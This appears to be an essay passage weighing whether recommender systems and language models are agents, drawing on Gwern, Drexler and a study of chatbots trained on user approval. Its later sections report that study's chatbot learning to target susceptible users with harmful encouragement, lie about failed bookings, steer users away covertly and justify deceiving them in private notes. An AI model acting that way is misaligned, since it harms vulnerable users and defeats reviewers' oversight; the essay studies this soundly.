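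The rest of the argument is that an agent can choose the data it learns from, as a bandit does when it tests an unfamiliar article, while a tool makes its best guess from the data it has. Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, because it can choose to do nothing except answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting helps, and a long enough horizon for the gains from exploration to make up for the losses.

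The history of feeds fits the argument about delay. Facebook's engineers once set the whole ranking formula by hand, and later set only the weights. At Kuaishou, RLUR now sets the weights too. A system administrator who commented on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* described the same progression in office automation. The administrator first writes a program that answers a question and, once the answers are reliable, lets it act with as little human input as possible.

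Gwern also disputes the example of Google Maps. He writes that Google doubtless tests versions of the app to increase use. Drivers follow the directions, which changes the traffic, and data about the new traffic goes back to Google. He suggests calling the app a "secret agent" because its real objective is hidden. A click predictor whose versions compete in A/B tests could also have a hidden objective.

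Gwern cites YouTube's move from predicting the next video to using REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, as evidence that agents are worth building. In a 2019 talk that he quotes, the lead author called it "the largest single launch improvement in YouTube for two years". The speaker attributed the gain to counting the later effects of recommendations. He said that YouTube could "lead the users toward a different state" instead of recommending what was familiar. In reinforcement learning, a user's state includes what they have recently watched, so leading users to a different state needn't mean changing their opinions, but the remark does present steering them as a benefit.

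The published gains from optimizing long-term engagement are modest. In live tests, daily users at Kuaishou and podcast listening at Spotify each rose by less than 2%, and neither test isolated the effect of the horizon. YouTube's REINFORCE tests didn't vary the horizon. In Kuaishou's simulator, looking beyond the next visit brought users back only about 2% sooner. Replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one substantially reduces the time people spend on it, so ordinary prediction probably accounts for most of a feed's commercial value.

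Even small gains matter to a large service. If a service earned $50 billion a year from advertising, and that revenue rose in proportion to use, 0.5% more use would be worth $250 million a year. That is reason enough to adopt long-run training, but a competitor without it would be unlikely to go out of business.

Gwern's assumption about data also fails for many recommenders, which learn from logs that other systems produced. In VK's offline tests, REINFORCE lost its lead over plain prediction once both could search ahead. So far, recommenders support only a weak version of Gwern's claim. Companies move towards agents where they benefit, but slowly, and the advantage is a percent or two.

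### Valuable systems that stay narrow

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, expects the most capable AI to arrive as a large collection of services, such as translating, designing a spacecraft or driving a car. This collection, which he calls "comprehensive AI services", includes one that develops new services, so AI could keep improving without any single system that pursues goals of its own. He argues that customers want the services, that no one service needs every skill, and that a general agent would therefore add risk without adding much value.

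He also argues that stronger optimization makes systems narrower, because anything a system does outside its task makes it less efficient. A recommender service, for example, has tens of milliseconds to choose a slate, and a ranker that also modelled national politics or its owner's legal position would be slower without getting more clicks. More training would improve RLUR's choice of ranking weights, but it could never teach RLUR to send an email or rent a server.

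Drexler expects people to hand over fast, tactical decisions and keep the strategic ones. A system that could make an excellent strategic decision could also suggest excellent options, and managers would have time to choose among them. Feeds mostly follow this pattern, with software choosing the slates and managers deciding what counts as success. RLUR is a partial exception because it sets weights that were a matter of company policy at Facebook, but Kuaishou's engineers still chose the goal of getting users to return sooner.

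Drexler accepts that narrow systems can do harm. He points out that companies already use AI to make games more addictive and to build comfortable filter bubbles, and he sees "enormous scope" for advanced systems to please people while harming them. For one version of the problem, he proposes changing what an adviser optimizes. An AI adviser trained to produce results has a reason to manipulate its client, because ignored advice produces no results. If it is trained only on how good the results would be if the client followed the advice, it gains nothing by manipulating the client.

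Suppose a service can show a documentary under an accurate title or a misleading one. With the accurate title, 10% of users pick it and watch for 20 minutes on average. With the misleading title, 25% pick it and watch for 12 minutes.

| Title | Minutes per display | Minutes per user who picks it |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 2.0 | 20 |
| Misleading | 3.0 | 12 |

A recommender that maximizes minutes per display would choose the misleading title, while one trained on Drexler's principle would choose the accurate one. But the second recommender would also rank a video highly if one person in a million wanted it and watched for hours. And if it also counted minutes from later visits, it could still gain by changing people's tastes after they picked a video. Drexler expects competition to favour whatever appeals most, as it does with news that spreads whether or not it is true.

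Recommenders may also have stayed narrow only because narrow models were the best available. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after the report *Reframing Superintelligence*, objects that the report left readers imagining a separate model trained from scratch for every task. Companies now train foundation models, large models that learn from very broad data and that developers adapt to many tasks. In an update to the report, Drexler answers that his abstract picture fits today's AI quite well, although language models are unlike anything he had anticipated. The newsletter Import AI (2026) credits him with foreseeing that people would first meet powerful AI as many interacting services.

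A foundation model can provide a narrow service, but it has many abilities that the service doesn't need. That weakens the comparison with RLUR, whose limits are part of its design. Drexler already conceded in his report that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

### Five properties in place of one label

Both Gwern and Drexler can cite recommenders because the word "agent" covers several properties, and a recommender can have some of them without the others. At least five matter here:

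- **Horizon:** how far ahead its rewards reach.
- **Range of actions:** what it can do, from ordering a list to running any program.
- **World model:** whether it represents how its actions lead to outcomes, and how much of the world that covers.
- **Generality:** how many different kinds of task it can do.
- **Awareness of its own situation:** whether it represents that people built it, can retrain it and can switch it off.

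The table compares three kinds of recommender with what Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking requires. The third kind is the language model that writes search suggestions for Taobao.

| Property | Click ranker | Recommender trained on return visits | Taobao's language model | Does the power-seeking argument need it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | one response | days or weeks | the list it is writing | Yes, because power usually pays off later |
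| Range of actions | order a catalogue | order a catalogue or set weights | write short search suggestions | Yes, wide enough to gain power |
| World model | forecasts of responses | learned values, rarely a model of the user | broad knowledge from text, not used to plan ahead | Yes, used for planning |
| Generality | none | none | broad model, narrow job | Not strictly, if it excels at tasks that confer power |
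| Awareness of its situation | none | none | none reported | Yes, including what losing power would mean |

Companies have extended the horizon of recommenders more than any other property. A longer horizon is enough to reward a recommender for changing its users, but not for resisting a shutdown. RLUR's inputs and actions concern users and videos, so it cannot represent Kuaishou's engineers replacing it or prevent them from doing so.

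A list of a recommender's properties is more useful to a safety team than a verdict on whether it is an agent. The team should test for shifts in users' preferences when it lengthens the recommender's horizon, and when it gives the recommender new actions, it should ask what those actions could do outside the feed.

The list is little help in judging whether a mixture of properties is stable, because adding one may make another more valuable. Records of what users do months later are scarce, so a company that lengthens the horizon has a reason to build a model that simulates users. VK's researchers partly did this when they added a model of the listener and searched through possible sessions. Gwern argues that an algorithm can do more the more of its surroundings it can model and control. If he is right, a recommender with only a long horizon is a step toward a broader system. The evidence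 so far can't settle this, because few companies have published systems with both a long horizon and a model of the user.

### Recommenders that write

Language models could give recommenders several of the missing properties at once. Some companies use them to generate codes that stand for items, so the output is still a choice from the catalogue, while Taobao's system writes ordinary language.

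Xu and colleagues describe the model's input as a short text with the user's gender, age, occupation and city, followed by recent searches and clicks. In their example, a 44-year-old medical worker in Beijing has just clicked on a handwoven sachet and searched for another kind, and the model must write ten searches to suggest to her next. A ranker would need records of other shoppers who made similar choices. A language model can also use whatever it learned from its training text about sachets, hospitals and Beijing.

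Taobao uses two versions. One learns from cases where the app showed three suggestions and the user clicked at least one. The other learns from everything a user did in the app between first opening the search page and leaving for the day. A larger language model writes reasons connecting each group of past actions to new searches, and the second version learns to produce such reasoning itself. Reasoning takes too long to do while a shopper waits, so this version does it in advance and stores a table matching past actions to suitable suggestions. A broad model can therefore be used in the feed despite the time limit that kept older recommenders narrow.

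The system optimizes for the user's near-term intent, but a fairly small change would give it a longer horizon. Engineers could replace the click prediction in its reward with a prediction of whether the user returns next week, much as Pinterest added predicted revisits to its ranking. They could also let the model address the shopper directly instead of suggesting searches. Xu and colleagues don't propose either change, but both changes use methods that companies already have.

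It is harder to deliberately give a model awareness of its own situation, and a shop has little reason to want that. But if a model was trained on much of the web, its training data presumably includes discussion of A/B tests, retraining and companies switching off AI systems. It is unknown whether any of this affects the search suggestions the model writes.

### Language models trained on users' approval

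A ranker can influence people only by choosing among existing posts, while a language model can write whatever gets the response it was trained to increase. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when that response is a thumbs-up. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that its developer had already trained to be safe. In each round, it talked to simulated users, and the researchers retrained it on the users' ratings of its replies. They point out that companies train recommenders in the same way, on users' responses to the recommenders' own suggestions.

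Other language models played the users and wrote the 128,000 opening situations. At first, every simulated user could be won over by harmful replies.

| Setting | Opening situations | Turns | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | 76,800 | 1 | to encourage drug use, violence or theft when the user wanted encouragement |
| Booking a trip | 12,800 | 2 | to claim that a failed booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
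| Advice about a risky act | 25,600 | 2 | to leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | 12,800 | 1 | to agree strongly with the user, however extreme the view |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only some users reward harmful replies. The opening text described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and give everyone else sensible advice. It still did so when the text included no explicit statement that they were gullible.

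Training finds this pattern because targeting susceptible users raises the average reward. Suppose a sensible reply earns +1 from an ordinary user and −1 from a susceptible one, and a harmful reply earns the reverse. If 2% of users are susceptible, a chatbot that is always sensible averages 0.96, one that is always harmful averages −0.96, and one that adapts to each user averages 1.00. Targeting gains only 0.04, but the reward includes no penalty for it.

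Targeting is also hard to detect. If 2% of users are susceptible, a reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. The model trained with that share of susceptible users scored about the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. A/B tests on a feed have a similar weakness, because an average over millions of people can hide serious harm to a few.

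The fixes worked only partly. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when those examples made up 75% of the data. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and learned instead to steer users away from booking. That is harder to catch, because raising doubts about the weather in New York looks like ordinary advice.

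These results came from horizons of one or two turns. In the therapy setting there was no later reward, so the chatbot wrote what the user would approve of. In the advice setting, it gained by influencing what the user did next, because the simulated users enjoyed the risky act and rated later replies more highly. Williams and colleagues admit this is unrealistic. They also tried horizons of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much. Keeping a system myopic removes the reward for slowly changing someone's tastes, but it doesn't stop a system that can write from exploiting the tastes and weaknesses people already have.

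The researchers let one model write private notes before it replied. In them, the model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often showed a willingness to deceive people for their own good. Rankers don't write such notes, so this is a new kind of evidence about intent. It is weak evidence, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

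The main limitation is that no real person took part. Williams and colleagues argue that the problem would arise even if only a small minority of real users rewarded harmful replies. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which real people rated answers to factual and coding questions, and training on human ratings made the model better at misleading the raters. The model had no history with these raters, so it could not adapt to each one as a chatbot with a user's history could.

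### General-purpose agents

Recommenders are no longer the main example of agency in commercial software. AI companies now sell general-purpose agents that can search the web, write and run programs, and work on a task for hours with little supervision. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that laboratories build agents because agents make business sense and users want them. On this point Gwern's forecast has done better than Drexler's, although companies sell many of these agents as services for limited tasks, as Drexler expected.

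Companies that already had profitable recommenders have built general agents anyway, so recommenders didn't remove the demand for general agents. This matters for Carlsmith's premise about incentives, which the success of recommenders had seemed to weaken.

A recommender trained on retention has far fewer actions and much less knowledge of the world than a coding agent, but its objective covers the same person's behavior over weeks, while a coding agent's objective usually ends with the task. A chat assistant trained on whether people come back next month would combine the recommender's long horizon with the coding agent's broad abilities. Williams and colleagues cite developers who already retrain chatbots on responses from live users, and they list greater use of the platform among the reasons.
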